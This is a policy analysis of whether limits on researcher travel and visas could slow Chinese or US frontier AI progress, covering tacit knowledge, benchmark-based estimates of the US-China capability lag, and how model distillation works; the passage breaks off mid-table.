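# Whether limits on researcher mobility could slow a rival's frontier AI progress

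## What limiting researcher mobility means and what it would have to achieve

A mobility control is any legal or contractual limit on where a researcher may study, work or travel. China has for years restricted the foreign travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state firms. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, China extended these restrictions in 2026 to private artificial intelligence companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, where some founders, researchers and executives now need official approval to travel abroad. The United States can control mobility by deciding which foreign students and engineers receive visas.

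The US and Chinese governments are both focused on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Analysts express a country's position as a lag, the time between one country's labs reaching a level of capability and the rival's labs reaching it. Chinese labs trail US labs, so the main question is whether the United States could lengthen that lag, or at least slow Chinese progress, by limiting the movement of researchers. China also limits the movement of its own researchers, which raises the question of whether those limits could slow US progress.

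### What it takes to build a frontier model

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides modern AI into three components. Data are the text, images and other examples a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that determine a model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds people, who produce the other three inputs and run the training.

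To train a model, developers first collect and clean data. They then spend weeks or months on pre-training, in which the model acquires broad knowledge by processing the data on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

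People make the choices that determine whether that money is well spent, such as how many layers the model should have, which data to use, and how many times to train on each example. They also come up with new ideas. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, needed no more data or compute than researchers already had.

A government can stop some of these inputs at the border far more effectively than others. Chips are physical objects, a single Taiwanese company makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The owners of data and algorithms can keep them secret for a while, but because they are information, anyone can copy them very easily after publication. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

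People fall somewhere in between. A state can turn them away at the border, but no official can measure what a researcher knows, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may direct where people go and with whom they associate. Sastry and colleagues name student and work visas among the exceptions. They rate compute "high" on how easily someone can keep others from using it, and data, algorithms and talent "medium". Talent is the only input they rate "low" on how easily an outsider can quantify it. These ratings are one group's judgements from early 2024, not measurements, but they give a reason to expect controls on people to be less precise than controls on chips.

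### Tacit knowledge, and the channels by which know-how travels

The case for limiting researcher mobility rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing or by working beside others and that is hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the standard example in *Tacit Knowing*. He knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance on it. If papers and code held everything that a lab's staff knew, mobility controls would do very little, because papers can cross borders without the staff.

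In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi write that someone with plenty of book knowledge who attempts a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first and learn slowly, if at all. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) suggests that in AI, the knowledge missing from written instructions includes leading firms' tooling practices and rules of thumb, which other firms could acquire by hiring their staff. Economists call this mechanism "learning by hiring". The paper's hypothesis is about companies in general, and whether it holds between US and Chinese labs is a separate question.

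Readers usually need some tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case, a point that *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes about skilled work generally. A rival that obtains a document may therefore still be unable to use it. Experts also pass on their skill by working with others, and their time is limited, which limits how quickly one newly arrived expert can teach a whole lab.

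Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into machines that any laboratory could buy. A control on this kind of know-how therefore works only for a limited time.

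A channel is a route by which know-how reaches a rival. Movement of people is one. The others need nobody to move:

- published papers;
- open weights, meaning a model whose developer publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that store what it learned), so that anyone can run, study and modify it;
- distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- theft of files, such as code or unpublished parameters.

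These channels differ in what they can deliver. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it helps a follower catch up but cannot by itself put anyone ahead of the leader. A file can hold a finished model without the reasons behind its design. The people's share is the part of the total flow that moves with researchers, and mobility controls can act only on that part.

### The moves a control can block

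Controls are easiest to sort by the kind of move they block, because each kind gives the researcher a different chance to learn something or pass it on.

| Move | What a control looks like | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to study | Refusal of student visas, perhaps only in certain fields | Training in the country's universities | Study at home or in a third country |
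| Entry to work | Refusal of work visas; exclusion of some nationals from a lab or project | Learning inside a leading lab | A job at a rival lab, with whatever skill the person already has |
| Departure | An exit ban, or a duty to get permission before leaving | Carrying know-how out of the country | Remote advice; people who left earlier |
| Change of employer | A non-compete clause; a ban on working for certain foreign firms | Use of one lab's know-how at another | A move after the term ends |
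| Short travel | Refusal of visitor visas; approval before conference trips | Face-to-face exchange, and recruitment on the trip | Video calls, papers and online code |

Entry controls work slowly because they act before a person has learned anything in the country that imposes them. A student whom the United States refuses this autumn would have needed years to reach a position inside a frontier lab, so the refusal can hardly affect what Chinese labs know next spring. Controls on departure and on changes of employer act on people who already have the know-how. Limiting a senior engineer's departure or next job could matter within months, but it requires a state or employer to hold the engineer against their wishes.

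Some real rules cover several rows. China's approval requirement applies even to short trips, and The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the requirement now covers the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives.

### Two countries with different things to protect

The United States, as the leader, mainly wants to keep know-how from reaching Chinese labs. Chinese researchers who come to US universities and companies and stay add to US progress. Others become returnees, Chinese-born researchers who trained or worked abroad and went back to China, and they may bring valuable know-how with them. A visa officer cannot reliably tell in advance who will stay, so strict entry rules keep out both groups. Whether those rules hurt or help Chinese labs therefore depends on how many of the people refused would have stayed,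 and on what they do instead, since some may take jobs in China.

China's position is close to the reverse. Its labs have fewer secrets that US labs lack, but it has many researchers whom US labs would like to hire, so it can try to keep those researchers from reaching them. In March 2025 Beijing advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, reportedly because it worried about data leaks and technology theft as well as the poaching of talent, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. A limit on departure stops engineers who would have emigrated, but it also stops those who would have come back from a conference with new ideas.

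### The chain that must hold

For a mobility control to slow a rival, five things have to be true together.

1. The rival lacks some know-how, and the lack holds its progress back.
2. Other channels do not supply that know-how.
3. Researchers who move do supply it.
4. The control stops those researchers, or enough of them.
5. The controlling country does not lose as much itself.

Limiting mobility can slow a rival only if a lack of know-how is holding it back. If a lab knows how to train a larger model but is short of chips, blocking a hire does little to slow it. If the lab is close to working out a missing method on its own, blocking the hire delays it only by the time it still needs to do so.

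Limits on mobility can delay a rival only until it can get the same knowledge another way. Suppose a US lab devises a training method that becomes public nine months later, through a paper or an open-weight model that others can take apart. Stopping a researcher from taking the method to a rival on the first day would delay the rival by nine months at most. The possible delay is longer, and mobility matters more, when labs publish little or when the know-how is tacit and papers would not convey it.

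People who move can supply the know-how only if they have it and their new employer can use it. Someone who worked on a single component may know little about the rest of the system. An engineer experienced in keeping a cluster of 100,000 chips running has less to offer a lab with 10,000.

The control also has to work on the people it targets. Researchers can go through a third country or advise remotely, and some may already have moved. Suppose, for illustration, that people carry 40% of the know-how that reaches a rival, and a control stops half of those people, each carrying about the same amount. The rival then loses only a fifth of its inflow, and it may replace some of that by reading more papers, distilling more or training its own staff.

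A control on researcher mobility can also slow the country that imposes it. If *L* is the rival's lag without the control, *r* is the delay the control causes the rival and *c* is the delay it causes the controlling country, the new lag is *L* + *r* − *c*. A control that delays the rival by six months and the controlling country by four lengthens the lag by two months. One that delays both sides by six months leaves the lag unchanged, although the rival has still slowed down. Success depends on *r* if the government wants to postpone the date on which a rival has a dangerous capability, and on *r* − *c* if it wants to stay ahead.

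Limits on mobility can harm the country that imposes them in several ways. A country that refuses foreign researchers loses their work, and it may also lose those who already hold visas but no longer trust them to last. The Straits Times notes that China's curbs on its own researchers could make it harder for its AI firms to recruit and retain staff, and could push engineers with global ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers. Leaving early is also the simplest way to stay off a list of people the state considers important.

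### What "months", "years" and "nothing" mean

The delay caused by a control is how much later a rival's labs reach a given level of capability than they would have without the control. Nobody can observe when they would have reached it, so the length of a rival's lag doesn't prove whether controls work. A long lag could also come from a shortage of chips or money, and a short lag might have been even shorter without the control.

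Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a nuclear weapons programme, but that it makes early failures more frequent, raises costs and lengthens the schedule. If AI is similar, limits on researcher mobility could at most delay a rival.

"Years" here means that the rival reaches new capability levels more than twelve months later than it otherwise would. "Months" means a delay of one to twelve months. "Nothing" means a delay of less than a month, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation in model release dates. These thresholds are a convention, and different ones would change how borderline cases are classified. The delay can also be negative if a control sends home skilled people who would otherwise have stayed abroad.

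A single setback also differs from a lasting loss of speed. A lab that loses a key hire may fall three months behind, then return to its old pace and stay three months behind. If a control reduces the flow of know-how to a lab, the lab may progress more slowly for as long as the control lasts, and its delay will keep growing. That growth can be slow. At nine-tenths of its former speed, a lab would need about five years and seven months to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in five years, which is still a delay of months by the definition above.

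## How far Chinese labs trail US labs

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about three to nine months behind the best US ones. Much of that range comes from how analysts convert test scores into time. To measure the lag, an analyst looks for an older US model about as capable as the newest Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. Judging whether two models are equally capable is the hard part, because they rarely have scores on all the same tests and usually have different strengths.

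### One score per model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark stays useful for long, since the best models soon solve nearly all of it. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and much of the commentary on the US–China lag draws on Epoch AI's figures.

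The mathematics comes from item response theory, a technique for scoring exams. A student's chance of getting a question right depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch puts models in the place of students and benchmarks in the place of questions. An independent analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, sets out what Epoch estimates:

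- the ability *θ* of each model;
- the difficulty *d* of each benchmark, which is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it;
- the slope *a* of each benchmark, which is how sharply scores rise as ability rises.

In the usual form of the theory, the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))). Epoch fits all the abilities (*θ*), difficulties (*d*) and slopes (*a*) together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to weight the benchmarks by hand.

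On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one at 155 scores 73%, and one at 160 scores 88%. Scores then rise more slowly, to 95% at 165 and 98% at 170. The models at 165 and 170 are as far apart in ability as those at 150 and 155, but their leaderboard scores differ by only three percentage points.

The predictions can be close to actual scores. Anthropic, a US frontier lab, keeps its own version of the index. In that version, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130. Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Opus has an ability just under that, so its predicted score is slightly below 50%, and it scored 50.4%.

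The index assumes that one general ability underlies all the scores, so a model that codes very well but does mathematics badly gets a middling score that describes neither skill. The margins of error can also be wide. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2, in a table whose newest models date from December 2025.

### From points to months

The lag between Chinese and US labs can be measured backward, as the time since US labs first had what Chinese labs have now, or forward, as the time Chinese labs will take to reach what US labs have now. If US labs have been gaining *u* points a year, Chinese labs gain *v* points a year, and *G* points separate them today, the backward-looking lag is about *G*/*u* years and the forward-looking lag is about *G*/*v* years. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Most published figures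 are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure is a forecast that depends on guesses about Chinese labs' chips, staff and methods.

The best models score around 160 on the ECI, and yearly gains are small, so a small gap in points can mean a lag of many months. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year and Anthropic 25, so a five-point gap amounts to about four months at OpenAI's pace and less than two and a half at Anthropic's. The interval around Qwen3-Max's score is 13 points wide, which equals most of a year's gains at OpenAI's pace.

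The same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is also roughly eight points ahead of GPT-5, but it came out eight and a half months later. Converting the gap to months at OpenAI's pace therefore gives about twice Epoch's figure.

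The lag also depends on when labs release models. The backward-looking lag is the time since US labs passed the best Chinese model, so it grows by a month every month until a Chinese lab releases a better one, and then drops in a day. This helps to explain the range in the most quoted estimate. Epoch AI reports that, since 2023, US developers have built every model at the frontier of the ECI and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

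### A worked example with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (released 49 days earlier) on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (7 days earlier) on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (37 days earlier) on 12. Taken at face value, these results put China level with the US or a few weeks behind.

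Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 computed one from Epoch's early test results and Moonshot's own. The score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. By scaling01's figures, K3 ranked just above GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which followed on 5 March. Those releases came 5.3 and 4.4 months before 16 July. Interpolating between the two models also gives a gap of 5.3 months, because K3's score was almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's. When scaling01 drew smooth trend lines through all of each country's leading models, the lines were 6.1 months apart.

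The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow because it treats K3's score as exact. The 90% interval for that score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Going by the scores in Epoch AI's table for early 2026, K3 would be level with GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, at the low end, and a little over seven months behind US labs. At the high end it would match GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and be less than three months behind.

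To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched for a limited group of users on 7 April 2026 and which has an estimated ECI of 161. K3 was 5.5 points short. Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year on the analyst's trend line, so closing that gap would take nearly five months. Adding the more than three months that had already passed since April gives a lag of about eight months. The fitted line itself reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval from 7.1 to 10.6. The line for Z.ai, another Beijing lab, gives 8.8 months. A line through the best Chinese models from all labs gives 11 months, with a band from 8.7 to 14.4.

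On the same day, K3 was therefore about five months behind by one definition and nearly nine by the other, and neither figure is wrong. US labs had improved quickly between February and April, so Chinese labs needed more time to close the remaining gap than the time separating K3 from the US model it equalled. The forecasts come from one analyst, who had a provisional score for K3 and an estimated one for Mythos Preview, and they assume that Chinese labs keep improving at the same pace.

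That assumption now looks less certain. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027 if it loses access to computing power abroad (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If no Chinese model matches Mythos Preview before then, the forward-looking lag would be 14 or 15 months.

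### DeepSeek V4 and the dispute over CAISI's method

Estimates of the gap differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek released in April 2026. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, the lab's technical report, claims the best results of any open model, and a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes puts V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. On standard reasoning benchmarks, V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old.

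Commentators in the United States mostly thought the developers' estimate understated the gap. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap felt longer. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the estimate was broadly in line with the usual seven months, but that the gap might be widening.

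The US government's own testers arrived at a longer lag. On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI also uses item response theory, but a simpler version. Each task has a difficulty and no slope, so every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. These are its results for V4 Pro and two US models, starting with the tests on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind Claude Opus 4.6:

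| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
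| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. Nearly all of its lag comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built the first two, and neither PortBench nor this part of ARC-AGI-2 is public. CAISI weights domains equally, so those three tests carry half the total weight, because cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The overall scores, 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, imply that GPT-5.5 has about twelve times better odds of solving a given task. A suite with more mathematics and science would have produced a much smaller ratio.

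A sceptic can object that outsiders cannot check a private test and that CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. CAISI also ran every model with the same simple software for taking actions, and a Chinese lab could reasonably say that its model does better with tools built for it. CAISI capped how much text each model could process per task, and it concedes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Leaving out the slope also gives a noisy benchmark as much weight as a precise one.

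Most of these objections have good answers. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. Keeping test questions secret prevents labs from training their models on them. The strongest answer is that other testers found something similar using their own tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute placed V4 Pro five months behind on short cyber tasks and below a seven-month-old US model on long ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months is best read as the upper end of the range that V4 Pro's results support, because its benchmarks leaned towards the model's weak areas. The developers' estimate of three months, based on benchmarks where the model was strong, is the lower end.

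### Cyber tasks

Hacking skill is measured separately because governments worry about it most. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The second is a group of simulated company networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. The largest published example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

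On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as US models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it had trouble sustaining a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so it probably underrates them slightly.

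AISI warned that later open models might not match the jumps US labs had made with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, gave the first evidence on this. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest US models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

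The testers did not estimate the lag in months. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, CFR fellow Chris McGuire read their assessment as showing a lag of about six months on cyber and put the overall lag at six to eight months. The assessment alone can't support that reading, since K3's overall cyber score was based only on ExploitBench. The results do show that K3 is clearly behind the top models and that Chinese labs are making steady progress, with K3 ahead of a rival released only a month earlier.

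### Leaderboards that show a near-tie

Popular rankings suggest a narrower gap. K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch (NDTV, 2026). In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea wrote that the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

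Converting the percentage gap in LiveBench scores into time requires LiveBench's slope and the speed at which US labs improved on it. If LiveBench had the slope of 0.2 from the invented benchmark above, the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 would be less than one ECI point, or under a month at OpenAI's pace. With a slope of 0.05, it would be about three points, or between two and three months. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

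The estimated lag for a single model can differ by months depending on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems. When scaling01 measured K3 on that index, the backward-looking lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 on the ECI. By late November, Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points to 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That 28% gap came less than two months after Lea's 3%. Both figures can be accurate, but neither is a good basis for estimating a lag in months.

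### What pushes the figures up or down

Analysts date models by their public release, but US labs sometimes use a model for weeks or months before then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen the forward-looking lag in the example above from 8.6 to about ten months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a lag of six to seven months from public release dates and adds two months for unreleased models, on the grounds that Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The two months are one writer's estimate. The adjustment should be the difference between how long US and Chinese labs hold models before release, and Chinese labs do not publish that information.

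Labs also tune models to public tests. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included 12 for vision and 12 for agent tasks but none for cyber skills or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch's testers found K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 also points to GLM-5.2, which came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many of Z.ai's reported coding benchmarks but only matched the much older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. US labs can tune to public tests too, but the gap between self-reported and independent results suggests that public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is.

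The scores don't account for model size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion. If so, Moonshot needed a much larger model to reach a similar level, and in a crisis it could run fewer copies on the same chips. Few US developers publish model sizes, so this comparison is an informed guess. Not every Chinese model has this disadvantage, since V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks in CAISI's tests.

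Other features of the tests may make the gap look larger. Testers who use the same plain software for every model may miss part of what a Chinese model can do, a limitation AISI acknowledges in its own work. For the joint K3 assessment, the testers also switched off the safeguards on the US models. That is the right way to compare what labs can build, but the public versions of those models will refuse many of the same tasks.

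### A range for late 2026

The newest figures point to a lag of more than six months. Epoch put China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware reported in late November. *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware added that the lag could grow to nine months as US companies and the US government close off distillation and rented chips. That figure is a projection from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models.

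| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | US and Chinese models on the ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Open and closed models on the ECI | 4 on average |
| *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests | About 8 |
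| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on an estimated ECI, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3; 6.1 on trend lines |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Moonshot's trend and Mythos Preview, looking forward | 8.6, from 7.1 to 10.6 |
| CFR | July 2026 | McGuire's overall judgement | 6 to 8 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, by Epoch | 6 to 7 |

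Each estimate below six months has a weakness. DeepSeek chose the tests behind its own figure, AISI's four months covers only short cyber tasks, and K3's five months dates from its release day, when the lag was at its lowest. Epoch's four months is stronger evidence, but it compares open models with closed ones over a short period in which Chinese labs were releasing often. The longest lag that any tester measured directly in 2026 is eight months. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to a seven-month lag gives nine.

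The best baseline for judging what a mobility control would add is therefore a lag of six to nine months, with seven as the central value. This is a backward-looking lag in general capability. Nine to fourteen months is a better estimate of how long Chinese labs will take to match what US labs have today, and the upper half of that range depends on whether the late-2026 limits on chips and distillation hold.

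## What reaches a rival without anyone moving

Chinese labs trail US labs by only about seven months, although US labs have many times more chips. Chinese labs must therefore make some of their progress with relatively little compute. The more of that progress comes through papers, public products, open weights, distillation and theft, the less a limit on researcher mobility could slow them.

### Rebuilding a result from the outside

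When a lab releases a new kind of model, its competitors learn that such a model is possible and can put staff and chips on the problem at once, without debating whether to try. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke that barrier soon after the first man did. The competitors then collect the developer's public clues, test candidate methods at small scale until one works, and start a full training run, for which Epoch AI allows about three months.

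The best-documented case comes from biology. In late 2020 the British lab DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence far better than earlier systems. DeepMind published the method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which it had built without that paper. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not its detailed structure, its training techniques or its loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors during training. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones. RoseTTAFold may have needed half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

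The academics reproduced most of the result in about seven months. The details they lacked were secret rather than tacit, since DeepMind could write them down.

The second case is closer to the US–China race. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Within three months, DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model, R1, and Alibaba had released one called QwQ a week later, according to *Uncomfortably close*. Google followed in December, and DeepSeek released the finished R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks.

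These cases probably make copying look easier than it is, because labs announce only the copies that work. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delay was longer than the gap between the announcements. DeepSeek was also well prepared, having published its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO, earlier in 2024. Rumour and job changes could have helped the labs in San Francisco, where staff of rival companies know one another, but rumour and job changes are a less obvious explanation for DeepSeek and Alibaba, both in Hangzhou.

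A follower saves money as well as time. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. US labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and training tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and much more cheaply some months later. A lab that waits can spend the savings elsewhere.

Copying ideas doesn't remove the rest of the work of building a model, however. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need those three months to train with it, while the leader moved on. The lab also has to find out what works on its own data and chips. Epoch AI notes that two of the main Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn all they needed from public information, they could skip most of those experiments.

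### What open weights and stolen files give away

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how its layers are arranged, how many parameters each has and how the model handles long texts. They can also run the model, retrain it and train another model on its outputs. But they can't tell from the weights what data the developer used, in what order, or what else the developer tried and dropped.

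The missing data recipe may be the most valuable part. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the improvement in how much capability labs get from a given amount of compute. If so, a downloaded model leaves out much of what a rival would need to build the next one.

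More know-how now leaves China through open weights than enters, because Chinese labs build most of the strongest open models. US engineers can study DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while generating text. Chinese labs benefit mainly by learning from one another without hiring one another's staff. The US contribution has shrunk. Epoch AI reports that Meta, once the leading US advocate of open models, planned to release its next generation with closed weights and to offer open versions "eventually".

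US labs also publish less about their methods than they used to. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how capability depends on compute, data and model design. They call today's disclosure minimal. Chinese labs vary in how much they release. DeepSeek still publishes weights and long technical reports, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1's success. Alibaba, however, keeps its best models closed, including Qwen 4, according to Tom's Hardware.

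Secrecy makes insiders more valuable to a rival, but the effect may be modest. Fist and colleagues think most frontier companies in both countries already understand the general science of AI progress, except for recent breakthroughs that Chinese companies haven't matched.

Theft could end the lag for a particular model overnight, whereas distillation has a steady effect on today's lag. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, writes that well-resourced states can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't prevent it.

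### How distillation works

A lab that wants to distil a rival's model goes through five steps:

1. It gets access, through ordinary accounts or through resellers if the rival doesn't serve its country.
2. It writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, often in tens of thousands of variations.
3. It records the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if the rival's model displays it.
4. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code in them.
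5. It trains its own model on the rest.

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the strict sense of distillation, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. Training minimises −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's. If the teacher gives "so" 60%, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%, the student learns three numbers from one position in the text.

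An outsider who pays to use a closed model usually sees only the token it outputs, say "so", and not the probabilities of the alternatives. The loss used to train the student model, which would otherwise be a sum over all possible tokens, shrinks to −log *q*("so"), where *q* is the student's probability for that token. The student then needs many more examples to learn that "therefore" was also a good choice. Most Chinese distillation of US models takes this weaker form, but it can still be effective.

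DeepSeek demonstrated as much with its own models. It collected about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly four billion tokens in all, and trained four sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on them. Epoch AI gives these scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on the GPQA science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
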